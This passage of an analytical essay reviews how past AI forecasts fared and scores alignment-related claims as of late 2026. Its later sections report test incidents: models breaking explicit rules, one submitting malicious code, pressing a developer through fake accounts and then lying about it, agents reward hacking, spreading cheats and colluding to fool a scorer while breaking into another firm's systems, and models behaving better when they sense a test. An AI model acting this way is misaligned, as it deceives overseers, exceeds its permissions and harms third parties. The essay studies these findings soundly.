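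Critics object that people picked examples to fit Moravec's paradox. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, wrote that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines, and predicting hit songs is hard for both, but neither interests AI researchers much. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Overall, difficulty for people does not predict difficulty for machines. But if someone leaves out the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* attributes the same effect to memory, since surprising examples are easier to recall than expected ones.

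The objection refutes the paradox as a general law, but not a weaker version of it. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth group assumed that human intuitions about difficulty were accurate. If how easy a task is for people is unrelated to how easy it is for machines, as in the example of 100 tasks, those intuitions were still a bad guide.

Language models show that which faculties are hard to engineer also depends on the method. For a conventional program, multiplication is trivial and conversation is nearly impossible. In 2020 GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs but got about 70 percent of two-digit multiplications wrong. Progress in research-level mathematics came later and has supported Erdil's version of the paradox. In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons,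 and progress has followed that order so far. Narayanan, by contrast, wrote in January 2026 that superhuman reasoning was a myth, but AI has since solved several famous mathematical problems. He had also suggested that the real limit might be a shortage of ways to check answers, and mathematics does not have that shortage.

Robots have improved unevenly. In April 2025 the fastest humanoid robot in a Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes, and most of the 21 starters did not finish. A year later a robot finished in about 50 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. Progress on household work has been slower. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were new to them, though not always successfully. That October another company, 1X, began taking orders for a home robot that relied on remote human operators for chores it could not do alone.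 Tidying any kitchen is closer to a faculty than to a task like running a prepared course, so Moravec's claim now holds better for handling objects than for walking and running.

Moravec's paradox does not explain the error about chess. Chess is hard for people and was easier for machines than vision, as Moravec would have predicted. But Simon still allowed only a quarter of the time it took.

### The first-step fallacy

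Hubert Dreyfus used "first-step fallacy" to mean the belief that an early success is a step along a continuous path to the goal. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. A forecaster who makes this mistake assumes that a working demonstration completes a known share of the work. Muehlhauser quotes Danny Hillis, who found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. By the time Hillis joined the laboratory a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

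The number of cases to cover grows much faster than the number of words or objects. The Georgetown–IBM translation program had about 250 dictionary entries. A system for general text might need 50,000, or 200 times as many. But words affect one another's meaning, and *n* words form

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs. That is 31,125 pairs for 250 words and about 1.25 billion for 50,000. The small dictionary therefore has 0.5 percent of the words but only 0.0025 percent of the pairs.

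Most pairs need no special treatment, but if even one in a thousand needs its own rule, the small system needs about 31 rules, which a linguist could write in a few weeks, while the large one needs 1.25 million. At the 700 rules per person-year implied by the 1986 estimate for Cyc, the large system's rules would take nearly 1,800 person-years to write. Counting only pairs also understates the work, because the right sense of a word can depend on several others at once.

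The number of ways objects can hide one another grows rapidly as objects are added. For any two objects on a table, either may partly hide the other, or neither may, which gives three possibilities. Three objects form three pairs, which gives 3³, or 27, combinations. Ten objects form 45 pairs, which gives 3⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10²¹. A program does not have to store each combination, because a good rule covers many of them. But a demonstration with three blocks is a poor test of the rules, because its builders can check all 27 combinations by hand.

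First steps do sometimes lead to the goal. Waymo's driverless service grew out of Google's early prototypes, and today's language models grew out of systems like GPT-2. But a demonstration alone does not show how much work remains, so it supports neither a critic's claim that nearly all the work remains nor a builder's claim that very little does.

### Misleading names

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then believed the names. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 performed some part of understanding. He thought the name of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver,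 which solved puzzles, had itself caused needless excitement, and proposed calling the program "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point about SHRDLU, a program that answered questions about coloured blocks. It responded sensibly to words such as "red", "big" and "pick up", but only on its simulated table. If someone had replaced "red" with "X17" throughout the program, it would have run exactly as before, but a person watching would have found it much harder to believe that the program knew what red was.

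Nobody names the internal parts of a neural network in this way, but people do name the tests. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, pointed this out in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). If a system outscores people on a benchmark called "reading comprehension", headlines may announce that machines read better than people, even if the questions cover only a small part of reading. She listed four fallacies:

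1. Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so any success at a task is progress towards the whole.
2. Easy things are easy and hard things are hard, for machines as for people.
3. A program or test has the ability that its name suggests.
4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine can have it without anything like a body, emotions or a social life.

All four fallacies listed in Melanie Mitchell's "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" lead to optimism. The paper appeared about 19 months before ChatGPT, when many forecasters were too pessimistic about language, and her list does not explain that error. Her fourth item, that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as separate from the body, has held up worst so far, because language models acquired a great deal of common sense without bodies. It may still matter for robots.

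The names programmers gave their routines explain little of the misjudgment where people could check the results directly. Anyone who read English could see that the machine translations ALPAC printed were bad. Names are more likely to mislead in work on consciousness, where terms such as "attention" and "awareness" can make a simple mechanism sound like an experience. Franklin guarded against this by keeping "conscious" in quotation marks.

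### Grind versus insight

Managers can often schedule work that needs only effort (grind), but not work that needs a new idea (insight). Armstrong and colleagues add that managers schedule even grind well mainly when they are not directly involved in the project. Papert and Lenat were both planning their own projects, and both mistook a problem that needed insight for one that needed only grind.

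Many forecasts based on computer hardware assume that more computing power will make a faculty possible to build. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expected computers to become a thousand times as powerful within a decade, which he thought should make it possible to build machines with the senses and movement of a reptile. The robots of 2001 had nothing like a lizard's agility. Moravec also pushed back his date for humanlike machines. In Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he recalled first predicting human competence within twenty years, on computers costing millions of dollars. In 1988 he "rescheduled" it for forty years ahead, on machines costing ten thousand dollars.

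Armstrong and colleagues' example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

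Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take much longer. Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude tried the problem directly in August and failed, though it raised the share of the relevant zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* still described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of this one might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the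 dangers of AI, as saying that forecasters still put the date at 2035 a week before the proof.

These errors support the claim that nobody can predict when an insight will come. They also show that a problem that needs insight may still be close to a solution. Armstrong and colleagues had claimed only that forecasts of such problems would have much larger error bars, so a solution could come surprisingly early or surprisingly late.

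The proof also blurs the distinction between insight and effort. Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge started from an argument that had settled a simpler analogue of the problem, and Claude supplied many of the further ideas. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article that contrasts this work, which took months of repeated attempts guided by an expert, with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. If running a model for longer produces new ideas, insight depends partly on effort and money. But the August attempt failed, and nobody could have known in advance how much more effort would be enough.

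Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well because a program can reject a faulty proof without waiting for a human expert. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything people can test definitively. Williams thinks they may not work far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Tests of common sense are incomplete, and there is no agreed test for experience, so effort is less likely to substitute for insight in engineering either one.

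Even grind can be hard to estimate, as Simon's forecast about chess shows.

### Change of method

Pessimists have usually judged how hard a faculty would be to engineer by the methods of their own time. Dreyfus, Bar-Hillel and Hut were each largely right about why existing programs failed. Armstrong and colleagues observe that Dreyfus did not foresee that researchers would develop new methods to overcome the problems he had described.

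Learning from data helped with several faculties at once because they shared an obstacle. Nobody could write down rules for recognising a cup, choosing the right sense of "pen", or telling a strong Go position from a weak one, and nobody could list everything that people know about trophies and suitcases. Once networks could learn this from examples, nobody had to write it down. Learned systems broke through in object recognition in 2012 and in Go and translation in 2016, and came close to human scores on the Winograd sentences in 2019. A sceptic who had judged all four by the limits of hand-written rules would have been wrong about each for the same reason.

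This change was hard to predict even though its main ideas were old. In 1988, when Moravec's book appeared, neural networks still lacked enough data and computing power, and their results gave good reason to doubt them. But computing power was already growing quickly.

Hinton made his forecast about radiologists, and Musk his about robotaxis, after deep learning had succeeded. Both expected too much, so a change of method does not explain their errors.

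### Incentives

People who need money or attention can gain by promising that a machine will soon have some mental faculty. Both the early translation researchers and MIT's vision group made their promises to government funders. Rivalry between countries can make funders more receptive to such promises. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, Japan announced in 1981 a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States responded partly by forming MCC, the consortium where Lenat began Cyc.

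Incentives can also favour caution. By the 1980s researchers had seen the early promises fail, and predicting an early date could make them look foolish. Muehlhauser cites a history in which older researchers of that decade warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. Critics also have an incentive to say "never" rather than "not with this method", because "never" attracts more attention.

Incentives cannot explain all of the optimism about translation, because experts with less to gain shared it. RAND's 1964 panellists answered questionnaires separately, with no audience to impress, and still expected automatic translators by 1972. But the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 gave much more cautious forecasts than the famous ones of the period, so incentives may affect which forecasts people publish more than what most experts believe.

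### Slow feedback

The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on experts in 1992 and concluded that the quality of their judgement depends mainly on the task. Weather forecasters and livestock judges do well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists do badly. Armstrong and colleagues applied his conditions to forecasts of when AI will arrive and found only one that such forecasts clearly meet, which is that people expect some errors. Five of the conditions are especially relevant:

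| Experts judge well when | Forecasting the arrival of a faculty |
|---|---|
| The task repeats | Each faculty arrives only once |
| Feedback is available | The result may come decades later |
| Experts agree about what they are judging | They often dispute what counts as the faculty |
| The problem splits into parts | It often does, but nobody may know how hard the parts are |
| People expect some errors | They do |

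A researcher who makes twenty-year forecasts may find out how only one or two of them turned out in a career. Researchers get feedback on their work much sooner, but it doesn't show them how accurate their forecasts are. MIT's vision group had years of experience with failing programs and still made its overconfident forecast of 1973. Steinhardt, by contrast, checked his benchmark forecasts after a year and did much better on his second attempt.

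Armstrong and colleagues suggest that experts can improve their judgement by breaking a problem down. This helps only if they can estimate the parts. The Dartmouth proposal and the Summer Vision Project both divided the work sensibly, but their planners had no experience from which to estimate how long it would take to make a machine recognise a cup or parse a sentence.

Slow feedback also does not explain why errors are so often in the same direction. Famous forecasts from the 1960s were mostly too optimistic, but if forecasters had merely been guessing, about as many forecasts should have been too pessimistic.

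### How the causes fit the five faculties

The ratings below are judgements of how far each cause accounts for the known errors about each faculty.

| Cause | Predicts | Vision | Translation | Common sense | Games | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by what people find easy | Optimism | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Some |
| First-step fallacy | Optimism | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Strong |
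| Misleading names | Optimism | Weak | Weak | Some | Weak | Strong |
| Incentives | Mostly optimism | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Weak |
| Change of method | Pessimism | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong for Go | None so far |
| Need for insight | Wider spread | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong for Go, weak for chess | Unknown |
| Slow feedback | Wider spread | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong |

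Forecasts about a problem that requires insight can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Papert overlooked the need for insight and expected too much, while Bar-Hillel recognised it but wrongly concluded that high-quality automatic translation would never be achieved.

The causes of optimism mattered most from the 1950s to the early 1970s, when researchers had impressive demonstrations but no way to extend them to ordinary conditions. These causes persist, as the promises about driverless cars show.

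## Claims now being tested about capabilities that matter for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, even if it can accurately describe what people wanted.

Some of the capabilities that matter for alignment belong to AI systems, such as understanding what people value, doing research, or finding loopholes in a task. These can raise the risk, lower it, or do both. For example, a system that can do research might help to solve alignment problems, or it might speed up the arrival of systems that nobody knows how to align. Other capabilities belong to the people who try to inspect what happens inside a system and shape its behaviour through training. Progress in what AI systems can do is not evidence that people are getting better at this work.

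### Understanding human values

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, by any available means. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from it, and an explosion throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive and unhurt, but he would always leave out some other condition. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

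The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He argued that writing down our goals "is difficult because human goal representations are complex". He compared this to vision, which also seems simple only because people do it without effort.

Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023) that language models had largely overcome this difficulty. He granted that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had never expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. His claim was about value identification, which he distinguished from mere understanding by its "transparency and legibility". Solving it means having a function that people can query about any outcome and whose output roughly matches a sensible person's judgment. Anyone could describe a plan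 to GPT-4 and ask whether it was acceptable, and the answers were usually good. Barnett did not claim that this solved alignment.

Yudkowsky and others replied that the worry had always been about what a system pursues. In May 2024 he added a note to his 2007 essay saying that the complexity of human values matters for "what you need to get an artificial superintelligence to want or value", not for what it could understand. Earlier writing had made the same distinction. His colleague Rob Bensinger published the essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* in 2013, and Bostrom had written that an AI with the goal of making people happy "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant" and still pursue the goal as written.

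The old texts support both readings, sometimes in the same book. Bostrom treated writing down human goals as a serious problem in itself, and Barnett is right that this part has turned out easier than it looked. Models learned from text to make judgements about human goals, as they did with common sense.

How much this helps depends on how a system uses the judgements. Suppose a model judges 99.9 percent of a million plans correctly. That accuracy is excellent for answering questions, but it leaves 1,000 plans misjudged. A powerful system that searches for the highest-scoring plan may well pick one of those, because a bad plan that the model overrates can outscore every good one.

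Tests in 2026 showed that AI models can know a rule and still break it. In July, the UK AI Security Institute published a study of how five models behaved in cybersecurity tests with explicit rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

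In a more serious case from another of the institute's tests that month, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, used fake accounts to press a developer to accept it, and then told people it had been an innocent mistake. Semafor's *Anthropic OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* compares this with Anthropic's written principles for Claude, under which it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

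The model's task was to attack computer systems, and the testers had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, so this was far from ordinary use. Still, ignorance of what people want cannot explain conduct that the model's own output describes as harmful. The incident supports Yudkowsky and Bostrom's distinction, but it does not show that more capable systems will pursue their own goals. Neither writer gave a date or a test for that prediction, so nobody can judge it yet.

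### Automating alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, which Leike called the largest investment in alignment ever made.

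OpenAI's announcement was unusually good as a forecast. OpenAI set a deadline of July 2027 and admitted that success was not guaranteed. It also gave a resolution criterion of sorts by writing that a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

In December 2023, the team published one well-known result. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the researchers studied a small version of that problem by training GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as good as GPT-2. On language tasks, the trained model usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its teacher but far below GPT-4's own ability.

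Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported that it never received the share of compute it had been promised. The Dartmouth organisers also received only half of what they had requested, but that money was controlled by an outside foundation. OpenAI broke up its own team and withheld its own computers. If the deadline passes without a solution, the technical estimate will not have been tested, but OpenAI will have failed to do what it said it would.

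OpenAI's next targets were about AI research in general. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In early September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), the company defines an intern as a system that handles clearly specified research tasks that people assign and oversee, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

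That gives an overrun ratio of about 0.9 (ten months ÷ 11). But "plausible" is as hard to refute as Minsky's "may", and OpenAI both made the forecast and judged it. People can be generous when they judge their own predictions, as Kurzweil was, so outside evidence is valuable here.

### What TasteVal measures

The best outside evidence on the kind of work OpenAI described comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, who compared 20 models with human experts on eight research problems. The problems include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Most tests of AI research mix up two skills, deciding which experiment to run and writing the code for it. Jaffe and Sherburn separated them:

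1. The model being tested, called the Researcher, reads the problem and describes an experiment. It cannot write or run the code itself.
2. A second model, the Coder, carries out the experiment and reports the results. The Coder is the same in every run, so a better Researcher cannot win by being a better programmer.
3. The Researcher interprets the report and designs the next experiment.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of work by one AI processor, or 120 hours in total. A program then scores the result on data that the Researcher has never seen.

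The 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, did the same job with the same Coder. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed ÷ processor hours the model needed

for reaching the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

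Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but how much better is unclear. Each of its runs cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average of a model's runs with the best human attempt, which was somewhat unfair to the models.

The pace of progress depends heavily on the measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, a rate that would multiply it by 64 over 18 months. Their final scores, regardless of how quickly the models reached them, have doubled only every 14.6 months, which would multiply them by about 2.4 over the same period. The final scores show no clear acceleration.

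TasteVal supports OpenAI's claim about the intern fairly well, though the winning model was Anthropic's. People chose the problems, which were well defined, and a run could last up to five days, so the tasks were close to OpenAI's definition. The results are much weaker evidence about a full researcher. The benchmark does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The best human runs began by measuring how much results varied when nothing had changed, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

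Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Some adapted or combined published methods, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either, so the result does not show a difference between models and people. Forty hours on a single processor may be too little to invent anything.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on alignment, they gave the models four problems and told them that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, these drops could be due to chance, and no expert attempted the harder version. But alignment research is usually like the harder version, because nobody has a program that returns a score for how trustworthy a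 new system is. An AI that does research may therefore be least useful on the problems that OpenAI's original team wanted it for.

### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

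The essay explains that this is difficult because most units in a network respond to many unrelated ideas, rather than to one each as researchers first hoped. This happens because a network can store more concepts than it has units by overlapping them. A sparse autoencoder partly separates the concepts by finding combinations of units that each stand for a single concept, or feature. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

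Researchers can also follow how features activate one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which then helps activate one for Austin. At the time, Anthropic had traced only a small number of these chains by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

His best evidence that the tools could find faults came from a contest in which one group at Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and a fourth that could only question the model did not. Some of the successful teams used interpretability, but they could also search the training data, so the tools account for only part of their success.

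Other specialists were less hopeful. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at recognising harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The simpler method looks for a direction in the model's activity that separates two kinds of labelled examples. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast later that year that he no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. He still considered interpretability useful as one safeguard among several.

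A basic reason for doubt is that a scan can miss things. If researchers have identified 30 million of a possible billion features, or 3 percent, finding no sign of deception among them is weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive. Amodei would presumably reply that the methods are improving fast, and that a doctor's scan is useful long before anyone understands every cell.

The results of 2026 support a modest version of his hope. In an experiment with injected thoughts, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear internal signs of something the model denied, so examining a model's internals can reveal more than asking it. The British institute found that neither questioning models about cheating nor reading their written reasoning caught every case (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study). These misses make internal evidence more valuable, but they do not show that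 anyone can yet collect it reliably. In Pearson-Vogel's experiment, the researchers had planted the thought, so they knew what to look for.

Amodei's target is hard to score for the same reason. Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can say whether a tool has found most of them. A contest with planted flaws gives a definite count, but people plant only flaws they can imagine, and a tool that finds nine out of ten of those might find far fewer of the ones that arise in training. The deadline is also unclear, because "by 2027" could mean by the start of the year, which is less than a month away as of early December 2026, or by its end.

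Amodei's statement was also a goal, which is weaker than a forecast. Elsewhere in the same essay, he forecast that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years, which means by some point between 2030 and 2035. Quoting 2027 as the date by which he expected success confuses the goal with the forecast.

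### Doing the task without cheating

Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. If developers measure those results with an automatic check, the system may learn to pass the check without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. Since training creates the habit, developers have hoped that better training would remove it.

In public, AI developers have usually promised to reduce cheating by their models rather than eliminate it. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that its Claude 4 models were 65 percent less likely than their predecessor to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks especially susceptible to them. That claim was specific, and the company's own measurements supported it. The broader claim that training will eliminate cheating has no agreed date or threshold.

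In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the most useful comparison so far. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The table gives rates for some of the 20 models:

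| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are far too large to be chance, and they show that greater capability does not make cheating unavoidable. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models and cheated least. The British institute similarly concluded in July that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is. In its cybersecurity tests, cheating rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Those figures are minimums, because the detection program may have missed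 some cheating. They are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks were different.

Small differences near the top of the table mean less, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happened. An agent scores 4 percent if it cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheats 4 percent of the time in each. A developer might be able to fix the specific fault in the first case, but in the second the agent could fail its user in any situation.

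Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually measure cheating by having people or other language models spot it, and both can be wrong. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable, but only for the loopholes that were built in.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. When the British institute replayed the scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real project, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. A low attack rate could therefore mean that a model behaves well generally, or only when someone seems to be watching. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents models from learning them in training, but models could still guess that a situation is artificial.

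An agent's low rate of cheating when alone may not hold in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems, even when agents had no record of what teammates had done. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

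These experiments were designed to make cheating spread, but companies already use agents in large teams. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. Some of them broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Testing agents one at a time could not have measured the risk that they would act together in this way.

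Training can also make models behave worse. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the year's incidents, adds that the company paused its riskiest reinforcement learning after examining what its models were learning from the training data. Training has greatly reduced cheating in some models, but no model that Gray Swan tested scored zero, and the same methods taught models to cheat.

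### Which claims are due

| Claim | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values are very hard to specify | 2007, 2014 | No date | Too pessimistic for everyday judgements; cannot be scored beyond them |
| AI may understand human values without pursuing them | 2013, 2014 | No date | Seen in tests; cannot be scored for far more capable systems |
| Core problems of superintelligence alignment solved | July 2023 | July 2027 | Pending; OpenAI broke up the team in 2024 |
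| AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Due; met by OpenAI's own account, ratio about 0.9 |
| Full AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Pending, with no agreed test |
| Interpretability detects most model problems | April 2025 | Start or end of 2027 | Pending; cannot be scored as worded |
| Interpretability reliably diagnoses very advanced AI | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Pending |
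| Claude 4 models 65 percent less likely to use loopholes | May 2025 | On release | Due; met by Anthropic's own test |
| Training eliminates cheating | Various | No date | Not yet achieved; cannot be scored without a threshold |

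## How to use the record when judging a new claim

Suppose a company announces in December 2026 that within three years some method will reliably detect dishonest intent in leading AI models. The announcement is invented, but it resembles the goal Amodei set for interpretability. Someone deciding whether to rely on it could take these steps:

1. Write the claim down with a resolution criterion.
2. Ask whether an existing method already works on a small version of the problem, and what would have to scale.
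3. Choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one.
4. Combine the possibilities into a single probability.
5. Set the date of the next check.

### Writing the claim down

Nobody could score this claim as worded, because "reliably", "dishonest intent" and "leading" are all open to argument. Long-range forecasts often have this problem. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* contrasts two forecasts for the year 2000. Anyone can check the 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon, but the 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" could mean almost anything.

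One possible criterion is that by the end of 2029 a tool must catch at least 90 percent of the lies in a set of answers prepared by outsiders and never seen by the tool's developers, while flagging at most 1 percent of the honest answers. Even a low rate of false alarms matters a lot when lies are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is dishonest, 100,000 answers contain 100 lies. A tool that just met this criterion would catch 90 of them but also flag 999 honest answers, so only about 8 percent of its alarms would be correct. That may be good enough for choosing which answers a person should inspect, but not for shutting a model down automatically.

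The usual mistake at this step is to choose a test, such as one with planted lies, only because it is easy to run. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* discusses asking several overlapping questions about a vague idea instead of looking for one perfect definition. Here, another question could be whether the tool finds lies that arose in training and that investigators later confirmed by other means.

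### Finding out what already works

Pearson-Vogel's group found signs of planted thoughts that a model denied having, so a small version of the method exists. To fulfil the claim, the method would have to work on much larger models, on lies nobody planted, and on subjects nobody was looking for. It would also have to keep working if developers trained models against it, since a model might learn to evade detection instead of learning to be honest. Extending the method to larger models may be mostly routine work, but the rest may need insight.

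A series of results that improve as people add data, computing power or labour is much better evidence than one demonstration, which is easy to mistake for a trend. Chess programs had such a series, but the 1954 translation program did not.

Forecasters can misread even a good series of scores. Todd says he made some of his errors because he didn't appreciate that, when scores grow by a steady percentage, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2 to 64 percent in two and a half years. Someone who saw it reach 8 percent after one year, and expected six more points each year, would predict only 17 percent by then. There is not yet an agreed measure to plot for detecting unplanted lies, which is a reason to give the existing methods less credit.

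### Choosing the reference class

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described an "internal approach", in which a forecaster thinks through the parts of a project, and an "external approach", in which the forecaster asks how long similar projects usually took. The internal approach tends to produce dates that are too early, even when the plan is careful. If ten independent problems could each delay a project, and each has a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Forecasters who add extra time for safety usually add too little, because they start from the original estimate.

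To compare projects in very different fields, Kahneman and Tversky suggested using the percentage by which each went over budget instead of its cost. The overrun ratio does the same for time, so it can be used to compare chess with translation.

They then combined the two approaches with a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (forecaster's estimate − class average)

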